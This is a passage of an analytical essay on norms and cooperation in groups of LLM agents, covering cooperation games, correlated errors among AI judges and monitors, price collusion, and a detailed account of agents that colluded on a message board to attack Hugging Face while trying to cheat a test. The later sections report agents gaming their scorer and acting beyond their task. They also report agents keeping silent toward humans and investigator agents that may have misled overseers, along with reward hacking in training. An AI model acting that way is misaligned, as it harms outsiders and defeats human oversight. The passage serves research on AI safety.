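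Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, studied a larger group of fifty agents, all running on the same model. The agents had no assigned goals and could choose whom to contact on three simulated social platforms. When the experimenters swapped some agents' memories, an agent moved about 60 per cent of the way toward behaving like the one whose memories it received. Swapping their written character descriptions had a slightly smaller effect. This shows that an agent's stored memories can account for much of its individuality. It does not show that identical copies would grow apart, because the agents' character descriptions differed from the start.

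Copies can also divide up work. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, had 18 agents running on one model produce three kinds of goods over 30 rounds. The agents settled into a stable division of labour even when all had balanced skills, and did so faster when their skills were complementary. But the researchers had also placed twelve of the agents in families and built a process for emotional and moral judgement into all 18, so the agents differed in more than their work.

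Copies do much worse when they have to act differently and can't agree on how. In one task from *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to choose different targets at the same moment without exchanging messages. With the randomness in their answers turned off, they never completed the task, even when one was labelled "leader" and the other "follower". They did better when each tried to predict what the others would choose. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers around 53,000 plays of various games, reports a similar result. Two copies of a model tend to do well when both gain from making the same choice, and badly when they need to take different roles.

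The same weakness matters when agents share something scarce. In the El Farol problem, each person wants to go to a bar only if it will not be too crowded, and everyone decides separately. If all reason alike, they all go or all stay at home. In earlier theoretical work, simple agents could keep attendance near capacity if their strategies varied. The AI agents in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) coordinated no better than people or simple rules, despite their greater ability to reason.

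General AI systems would presumably be able to talk, remember and take turns, so this failure need not prevent them from specialising. But an agent can have a role without having its own interest in it, and the memory swaps suggest that an agent's individuality might be shallow. If an agent's attachment to its work lay mostly in its memory, whoever controlled the memory could remove the attachment or give it to another agent.

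### Alike enough to agree, different enough to catch mistakes

Goertzel and Pitt's community relies on its members having similar ethics, and similarity would also help them agree on common rules. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different AI models made the same choice 53 per cent of the time when they benefited from matching, compared with 31 per cent for people. But members that are too similar may all have the same fault, and then none would notice it in the others.

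Suppose that five AI systems check another system's conduct, and each misses a fault 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 time in 100,000. If they are identical and always make the same errors, all five miss it 1 time in 10, and the last four checkers add nothing. Even a small amount of likeness does most of the damage. If just 1 per cent of faults are invisible to all five, and their other errors are independent, they will all miss about 1 fault in 100. That is a thousand times worse than full independence, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not help.

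Real models are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

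*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) has a result similar to the example of the five checkers. All nine AI judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, about 5 per cent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges of which of two answers was better. They estimated how many independent judges a group is worth using the formula

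*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three gave only as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. The correlation among leading models hardly changed when the researchers allowed for some questions being harder than others.

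The same three models did worse on a set of questions about safety, a topic closer to what members of a community would have to judge. They were right 71 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote among them was right only 68 per cent of the time. None of these studies tested whether AI systems would notice a peer breaking its word, and their errors on that task might be more similar or less similar than the errors measured here. Still, the results count against assuming that systems from different companies would provide independent checks.

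Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong models with weak ones made the group more independent. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the group's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. This is a difficulty for the community argument, which needs members of roughly equal strength, because the highly capable models made the most similar errors and the useful variety came from models too weak to match them. A weak model might notice a fault that the strong ones missed, but it would need other members to act on its warning.

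A group of AI systems might not settle on the right answer even when one of them has it. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best model's 90.5 per cent. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

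A community could instead investigate whenever any one member objected, but this would lead to false alarms. If each of five independent checkers wrongly objected to 5 per cent of innocent conduct, at least one would object to about 23 per cent of it, compared with 5 per cent for five identical checkers. The more varied the members were, the more disputes they would have to settle, and they would need enough common ground to recognise when a lone objector was right.

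## Whether groups of AI agents develop norms that sustain cooperation

Most evidence on whether AI agents develop norms comes from games that economists and psychologists designed for people. Researchers explain the rules to each agent, tell it what has happened so far, ask for its move, and repeat this over many rounds. Agents readily agree on a convention when none of them would gain by departing from it, but they are much less reliable when an agent could do better by breaking the rule.

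### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters and did not know they belonged to a group. Each group ran on a single model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama, with 20 to 40 runs per model.

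In every case the group settled on one letter without a leader, as did groups of up to 200 agents. This is a convention rather than a norm, because an agent that switched to another letter would only lose points.

The group could also have a preference that its members lacked, which testing the agents' first choices would not have revealed. When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no history chose each about equally often, but groups tended to end up with M because of how agents responded to mixed experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time. After the same failures in the opposite order, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

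Conventions were sometimes easy to overturn. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group (one agent among 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents. A few persistent agents might therefore spread a good convention or destroy one, although agents with something to lose might be harder to convert than agents choosing between letters.

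### Reputation over generations

Cooperation is harder when helping someone costs the helper something. If two agents will never meet again, the one that receives help cannot return it, but others may see the helper's generosity and reward it. This is indirect reciprocity. Suppose that help costs the giver *c* and brings the receiver *b*, and that a giver knows the receiver's record with probability *q*. In a standard model, a strategy of helping only those with good records can hold off agents that never help if

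*q* × *b* > *c*.

But the strategy has a weakness. When everyone is helping, an agent that would help even a cheat does just as well as one that would refuse. If agents that help anyone become common, cheats can return and exploit them. A stable norm has to count refusing to help a cheat as good conduct, so observers need to know whom an agent refused.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether agents would develop such a norm themselves. Twelve agents began with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. In each pair, one agent could give away any part of what it had, and the other received double that amount. With *b* equal to 2*c*, the formula requires givers to know the other's record more than half the time. After the first round, givers in this experiment always saw part of that record: what the recipient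 had last given, what the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

At the end of each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and then the group played again. Each run lasted ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs for each of three models. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. GPT-4o agents gave less over the generations, while cooperation in several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents rose for a time and then collapsed.

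The successful Claude groups came close to having a norm. Their strategies grew more elaborate and penalised agents that had given little by reducing donations to them. The experiment could not show that the agents had internalised a norm, because others might always see what an agent gave, and no agent knew which round was the last. Vallinder and Hughes had also told the agents to maximise their own holdings.

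The records were accurate and took no effort to obtain, which would rarely be true in a real community. People learn about strangers largely through gossip, and the people who pass it on may be mistaken or have reasons to lie. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and stopped growing among Gemini agents. As a next step, they suggest letting recipients review donors, which would test whether cooperation survives when reputation depends on what agents choose to report.

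### Sharing a lake

Agents in these two games could not talk to each other, but agents in GovSim can. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this simulation to study shared resources. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends.

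Greed leaves an agent worse off in this game unless the game is close to ending. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80. If everyone then takes an equal share of half the stock, each gets 8 tons a month instead of 10. The greedy agent gains 10 tons in the first month but loses 2 in each of the remaining eleven, or 22 in all. Even an agent that doesn't care about the others therefore has reason to hold back, if it can work this out and expects them to hold back too.

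Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the shared resource. Piatti and colleagues ran the game 15 times with each model, five times each with stories about a lake, sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most of the smaller models never did. Piatti and colleagues think the main cause was a failure to foresee the effects of overuse. When they reminded agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. They intended the reminder to prompt moral reasoning of the form "what if everybody did that?", but it also gave agents the sustainable amount, which they had often failed to calculate.

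Agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22 per cent more than those that could. The agents that could communicate spent most of their discussions sharing information and negotiating limits, and only about 1 per cent of what they wrote was excuses or punishment. To test how well such agreements held, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs in which the resource lasted fell from 8 to 5. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch, then cut back after the others talked to it. That group could teach its norm to a newcomer, but enforced it mainly through disapproval.

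### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, repeated the fishing game with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and let agents propose binding laws, written as short computer programs. Agents could preview a law's effects and vote on it, and a law that won a majority ran automatically every round. Each agent also needed 7 units of fish a round, from its catch or its savings, or it was permanently eliminated. Rehm ran each version of the game 40 times, five times per model.

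Where the lake could feed everyone, 21 of the 40 communities without laws lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 30 of those with laws. Rehm made six comparisons between communities with and without laws, which made it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance. After correcting for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Newer models seem to manage a lake better than those of 2024. Even without laws, the lake and at least one agent survived in 29 of the 40 runs, a higher proportion than the best model achieved in GovSim. But the comparison is rough, because Rehm changed the rules and the GovSim figure includes the pasture and the river, which agents found harder.

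Laws helped little when there was not enough for everyone. In the harshest version, five agents needed 35 units but the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28, enough for four. Only one community with laws survived without starvation, and no community without laws did. Agents often proposed exiling a member, but bills whose preview named the member to be exiled passed less than 2 per cent of the time. Agents also applied their principles unevenly. In seven of the eight models, they were more likely to support a removal bill they had proposed when the preview named somebody else. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for such bills 85 per cent of the time when a peer would be removed and 3 per cent of the time when they would be removed themselves.

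Rehm found that two changes each raised the number of surviving communities to 11. When agents could reason at length before acting, all 11 survivors removed members. When communities started with a treasury of 100 units, ten of the 11 kept all five members by sharing the money out. Agents could therefore agree on a fair rule when it did not require anyone to lose everything. This is evidence that they can build institutions, but weaker evidence that they develop norms, because the program enforced the laws and no agent had to.

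### When models reason before they act

Developers increasingly train models to reason through intermediate steps before answering, so it matters whether reasoning makes agents more or less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute to a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. A player gets back only half of its own contribution, but if all contribute, everyone's money doubles.

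Each game had one round, so nobody could punish a player afterwards. That makes these games the closest these experiments come to testing for an internalised norm. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
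| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o's high scores do not show that it has a conscience, because it cooperated much less when it reasoned before choosing. When Li and Shirado had the model work through 15 steps first, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

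The other rows show that reasoning is only part of the explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went on cooperating almost every time, while DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated in the first place. Differences in training probably matter at least as much. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the effect may be different in later models.

Selfish reasoning can spread through a group. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with 100 runs for each mixture. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents did better than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less, while o1 agents contributed somewhat more than they did without GPT-4o partners. Groups with two of each still ended with less than half their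 members cooperating.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in groups of seven agents over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute any number to a pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the group divided it. A contributor therefore got back about 0.23 of each token it gave. Llama 3.3 agents, which did not use this kind of reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini agents contributed 5.4. Yet o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed 11.1 on its medium setting and almost never free-rode. Most of these averages come from five runs, and two of the reasoning models had only one run.

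Reasoning had the opposite effect in the fishing games. The models that lasted longest in GovSim were those that best predicted the effects of their catches, and reasoning helped some of Rehm's communities survive. One explanation is that reasoning makes agents better at finding what serves them, which is giving nothing in a one-round public goods game but often restraint when a lake must last 12 months. This does not fully explain the results, because the o1 groups would have earned far more over ten rounds by cooperating. But Li and Shirado had told agents only that future interactions were uncertain, which weakens the reason to cooperate.

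### Rewards and punishments

Someone has to be willing to give something up to enforce a norm. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, agents chose each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

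People who had played an earlier version of the game punished more than they rewarded, by about five to three. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o agents almost never punished. Llama 3.3 agents still contributed as much as people did. Rewards also leave the group with more tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four. Rewards may work well among agents already inclined to cooperate, but they give less protection against an agent that can earn more by cheating than others will give it in rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence.

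Punishment can also leave agents worse off. In a second version of the donor game, a giver could spend some of its holdings to take twice as much away from its partner. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer, but they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, so the punishments themselves can't have contributed much. The warning that others might punish them may have been enough, or the result may be due to chance, as there were only five runs.

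Some models will accept a loss to punish a wrong done to someone else, which Omohundro's self-enforcing contracts would require. In Li and Shirado's test, GPT-4o did so 98 times out of 100, and the reasoning model o1 did so 59 times. But reasoning does not always weaken enforcement, since DeepSeek's reasoning model punished every time, slightly more often than its model without reasoning.

Most of these groups contained copies of one model, and mixing models can change how agents behave. In *Emergence World* (2026), a long-running simulation, agents that had followed the rules among copies of their own model behaved differently after extended contact with other models. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 explicit violations in the mixed world. Living among better-behaved agents reduced the Gemini agents' rate of violations only slightly, from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent, which suggests that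 some new members may not adopt a community's norms.

### Agents in the open

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its members discussed their own consciousness, proposed governments and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reviews earlier studies that describe some of this as spontaneous institution building. But this activity may not show what agents would do on their own, because people had set up the agents and a security flaw let outsiders post under any agent's name.

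In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post interrupts this schedule. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average length. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one whose gaps have a standard deviation equal to their average length scores 1.

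Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. About 55 per cent scored above 1, which he took as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear. He also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

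Posting times are an imperfect guide to how independently an agent acts. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may post irregularly because someone mentioned it, its owner's laptop shut down or it ran out of paid usage. The 55 per cent may therefore include agents that nobody was prompting. Regular posting also does not mean an agent's opinions are its own, because, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set out an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting.

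In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), software activated the agents every 20 minutes to follow a seven-step routine, which began with checking notifications and replying to any comments on their posts. Such an agent would look autonomous and sociable, even though a person had decided in advance that it would reply to everyone who commented.

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents developed norms. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they responded to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely changed in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with. No lasting leaders appeared, and agents had no shared memory of which agents were influential.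 Both findings could be true if agents in one community posted alike because they had similar instructions or copied the same templates, without learning much from each other.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for norm enforcement in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed 18 per cent of posts as likely to prompt action, and found that these drew a higher proportion of warnings than other posts. But they identified both by keywords, counting a post if it contained words such as "use" or "run", and a reply as enforcement if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". They had no data on whether any agent acted on the advice or heeded the warning. *Got a Secret?* (2026), drawing on this and other work, calls the enforcement inconsistent.

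The warnings may be the start of a norm, but they could also come from training, since developers train models to caution people about risky instructions and a model might do the same to another agent. Moltbook therefore provides little evidence of new norms and almost none of internalised ones. Such norms would also be hard to recognise there, because people choose the agents' characters, instructions and sometimes their words.

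### Copied norms and new ones

The same doubt applies to the experiments, because language models are trained on text about fairness, overfishing and the prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that cooperates may be repeating patterns from that text. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that some games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. Li and Shirado did not tell their agents that the public goods game would repeat, partly because the training data might include research on how to play it.

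This objection applies least to Ashery and colleagues' game. Humans have no custom of preferring Q to M as a name, so the groups must have reached their convention through their own interactions. They could still have learned from human writing to repeat what worked and to copy a partner after a failure.

GovSim's three scenarios, which involve fishing, grazing sheep and pollution, have the same mathematics, so an agent that responded only to the payoffs would do equally well in all three. The models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution. They may have relied on familiar ideas about overfishing. Piatti and colleagues suggest instead that the fishing scenario involves only one quantity, while the others require agents to relate two, such as sheep and grass.

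Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked more directly by rewriting their game as a story for two models. Llama 3.3 still cooperated and o1-mini still defected, so neither result depended on the original wording. But a new story can still evoke the same human norm. A stronger test would give the agents a game in which the act that sounds generous leaves everyone worse off. An agent that understood the norm's purpose would stop choosing that act, while one that was copying the norm might continue. None of the experiments described here included such a test.

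Wording had a large effect in Rehm's study. He had agents vote on a removal law from one of the games under different conditions. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would come only in a future crisis. In a separate test with a simpler law, adding one sentence could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5 per cent to 91 per cent. People are sensitive to wording too, but a standard is hard for others to rely on if one sentence can reverse it to this extent.

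It may not matter where a norm comes from if agents keep it. People learn most of their norms from others, and they do not usually think less of someone's honesty because it was taught by a parent. Norms copied from human writing may be safer than new ones, because people wrote them with people in mind, while a community of AI systems could develop norms that suited only its members. But agents may also copy rules that work only in human circumstances. Excluding cheats, for example, works only if they cannot easily return under new names.

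The donor game suggests that inherited dispositions and new norms may work together. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its holdings, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs where it failed. Those agents had no earlier strategies to learn from, so their generosity must have come from the model and from chance. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is one. If they are right, developers' choices could determine whether a community's norms ever get started, and a training change that made each agent slightly less generous could unintentionally prevent it.

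## How groups of AI agents treat people outside the group

Cooperation inside a group can harm people outside it. Two shops that stop undercutting each other are cooperating, but their customers pay more. The games researchers use to study norms among AI agents mostly leave out this kind of harm, because agents in them can help or cheat only other agents. Markets are more revealing because they have buyers as well as sellers.

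### High prices without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two AI agents set prices for two competing firms. In each period, each agent chose a price, then saw both prices and how much its own firm had sold. The agents did not know how demand depended on price. The researchers instructed them in everyday language to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion, retaliation or price wars. Neither agent knew that its competitor was a machine, and they could communicate only through the prices they set.

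The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price if they competed only once. The size of the gap depended on a few lines in the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but under the first version the firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist running both would have.

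A hypothetical market shows how such prices affect buyers. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 20 to make, and buyers want 100 − *p* units at price *p*. If the firms compete until the price falls to 20, they sell 80 units and make no profit. If they instead charge the monopoly price of 60, they sell 40 units and make a combined profit of 1,600. Buyers then lose 2,400, which is 800 more than the firms gain. They pay 1,600 more for the 40 units they still buy and lose 800 in benefit from the 40 they no longer buy.

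The firms can keep the price at 60 in the same way that players sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If they share the monopoly profit, each gets 800 a period. A firm that slightly undercuts the other gets nearly 1,600 once, then nothing if the other responds by selling at cost forever. Keeping the price high is at least as good when

800 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 1,600,

which means that *w*, the weight on the next period, must be at least 0.5. This is the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma with the customary payoffs. The sellers restrain each other because each can punish the other. Buyers can only buy less, so they are in a position a little like that of Hume's rational creatures who could not make anyone feel their resentment.

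When one agent charged a low price, the other tended to charge low prices for several periods, with the reaction gradually fading. Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents set higher prices because they were trying to avoid price wars. They reset a run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When they inserted a passage about undercutting the competitor instead, it set lower prices.

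The firms' human owners would have collected the profits, so these agents were not siding with machines against people. Human managers can reason in the same way. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with greater cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high while others favoured undercutting. With AI agents, however, firms might charge a cartel's prices without anyone agreeing to do so or even realising it.

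Older pricing algorithms could also learn to keep prices high, but only after long and costly training in the market, whereas a language model is already trained. The result held when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent, and again with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the original experiments. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun using generative AI to set prices, but an experiment with two sellers does not show that these tools are colluding.

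Agents may also avoid competing with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and could remember past rounds. The firms divided the market by specialising, without exchanging messages. It also describes a 2026 study by Affonso, in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers lost out even though they had their own AI agents, so an agent offers little protection if other agents can predict its mistakes.

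### A taste for machine-written text

Pricing agents gain by cooperating, but *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested whether models would favour other models' work when they had nothing to gain. Models chose between texts by people and texts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, on subjects that included products and scientific papers, and mostly chose the machine-written ones. The researchers also asked human judges to choose, because a text that people also prefer may simply be better. The researchers warn that models making decisions about money or jobs could discriminate against humans in general.

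Even a mild preference could matter if models made several decisions in a row. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications in three stages, and each stage passes 60 per cent of machine-written applications but only 40 per cent of equally good ones written by people. About 22 per cent of the machine-written applications would get through all three stages, compared with about 6 per cent of those written by people.

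A preference for model-written text need not involve loyalty. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed the data and found no sign that models gave extra favour to their own writing, which counts against the idea that each model recognised and rewarded itself. A shared taste for a certain style is a simpler explanation, since developers train models on similar text. This taste could still put applicants at a disadvantage, but they could avoid that by having a model rewrite their applications. The disadvantage would then fall on people who could not or would not use AI.

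In University of California experiments, models acted to preserve other models. Loyalty is a more natural explanation here, although Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers also thought the models might be copying human protectiveness from their training data.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents harmed outsiders while pursuing a goal of its own members. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. The makers of the test had unintentionally included many tasks that nobody could solve in the required way. Some agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face,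 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an attack without authorisation.

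The agents mainly wanted to pass their test. They had already worked out how to produce the answers it required, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They hoped that something at Hugging Face would tell them how the scorer worked. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

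| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources for general use | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system did the sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it closely. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read their records, so they could have passed without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

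### Fairness among the attackers

On the message board, the agents behaved in some ways like the community Goertzel and Pitt hoped for. They shared discoveries freely, and METR did not notice any of them trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. They developed conventions about who was in charge of a task, when others should hold off, and how to object. Once, an agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a copy looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and waited for objections before restoring the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the other for taking over.

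The conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents also sometimes posted under the wrong name. After one mix-up, some of them began on their own to sign their messages cryptographically, a small version of the verified identities that Brin wants for AI systems.

Some agents took risks for the others. The group needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin a volunteer's chance of passing. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its commitment because the result could save hundreds. The reluctant agent wrote that "continuity and fairness says go" and appears to have decided to honour its promise, though the investigators could not confirm that it did. A different agent thought it might be unfair to keep the discovery of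 a security weakness from agents that had deadlines of their own.

These agents reasoned about promises and fairness while taking part in a collective effort to cheat that led to an attack on Hugging Face. They considered what they owed each other, but rarely what they owed the company or its users. This is close to what sceptics predict of an AI community. But many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, so a failure to recognise that it was wrong does not explain why they rarely considered outsiders. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

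### Agents that objected

METR describes one agent that decided the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another kept using its access to Hugging Face but would not delete or restart the company's machines, because it thought the ethical risk was too great.

Only one objection clearly changed what another agent did to outsiders. An agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or veto. One vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. An agent with the same name as the objector also played a large part in starting the attack. If they were the same agent, it objected to manipulating a person but was willing to break into a company's systems.

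No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and some saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Others took their concerns to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

This silence shows how little the number of agents meant. If each of 700 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been

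0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. So either each agent was much less likely than that to raise the alarm, or the agents were not making independent decisions. Both are plausible, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one OpenAI research model and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting them as 700 separate consciences would be a mistake.

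The investigators may not have found every refusal. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. That leaves about 50 at most that did not, and METR does not say how many of them had ethical reasons. It also studied only agents that had used the board, so it would have missed any that found the board and left without a trace.

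AI agents also helped people investigate the attack. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR had teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents search them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. These agents made the investigation possible, but they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent's summary failed to make clear that a change submitted to Hugging Face's code was malicious and dishonestly labelled. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators did not catch either agent lying, but they could not rule out that some of their agents had misled them.

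A reviewer may do better if its only job is to catch dangerous actions. OpenAI offers its customers a system in which a separate model checks certain actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But it was not a member of the group, had nothing to gain from the cheating and received no messages urging it to help. The tests are therefore evidence that AI systems can recognise wrongdoing by other AI systems, but much weaker evidence that a community would correct its own members to protect outsiders. In the fishing games, groups persuaded a greedy newcomer to show restraint, but the members themselves had something to lose.

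### Training and the influence of the group

OpenAI attributes the incident largely to its training methods and the impossible tasks. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It had also used reinforcement learning, which strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, including cheating that nobody notices. For example, OpenAI asked an agent in training to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. Agents in training had also begun to find unofficial ways of communicating. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

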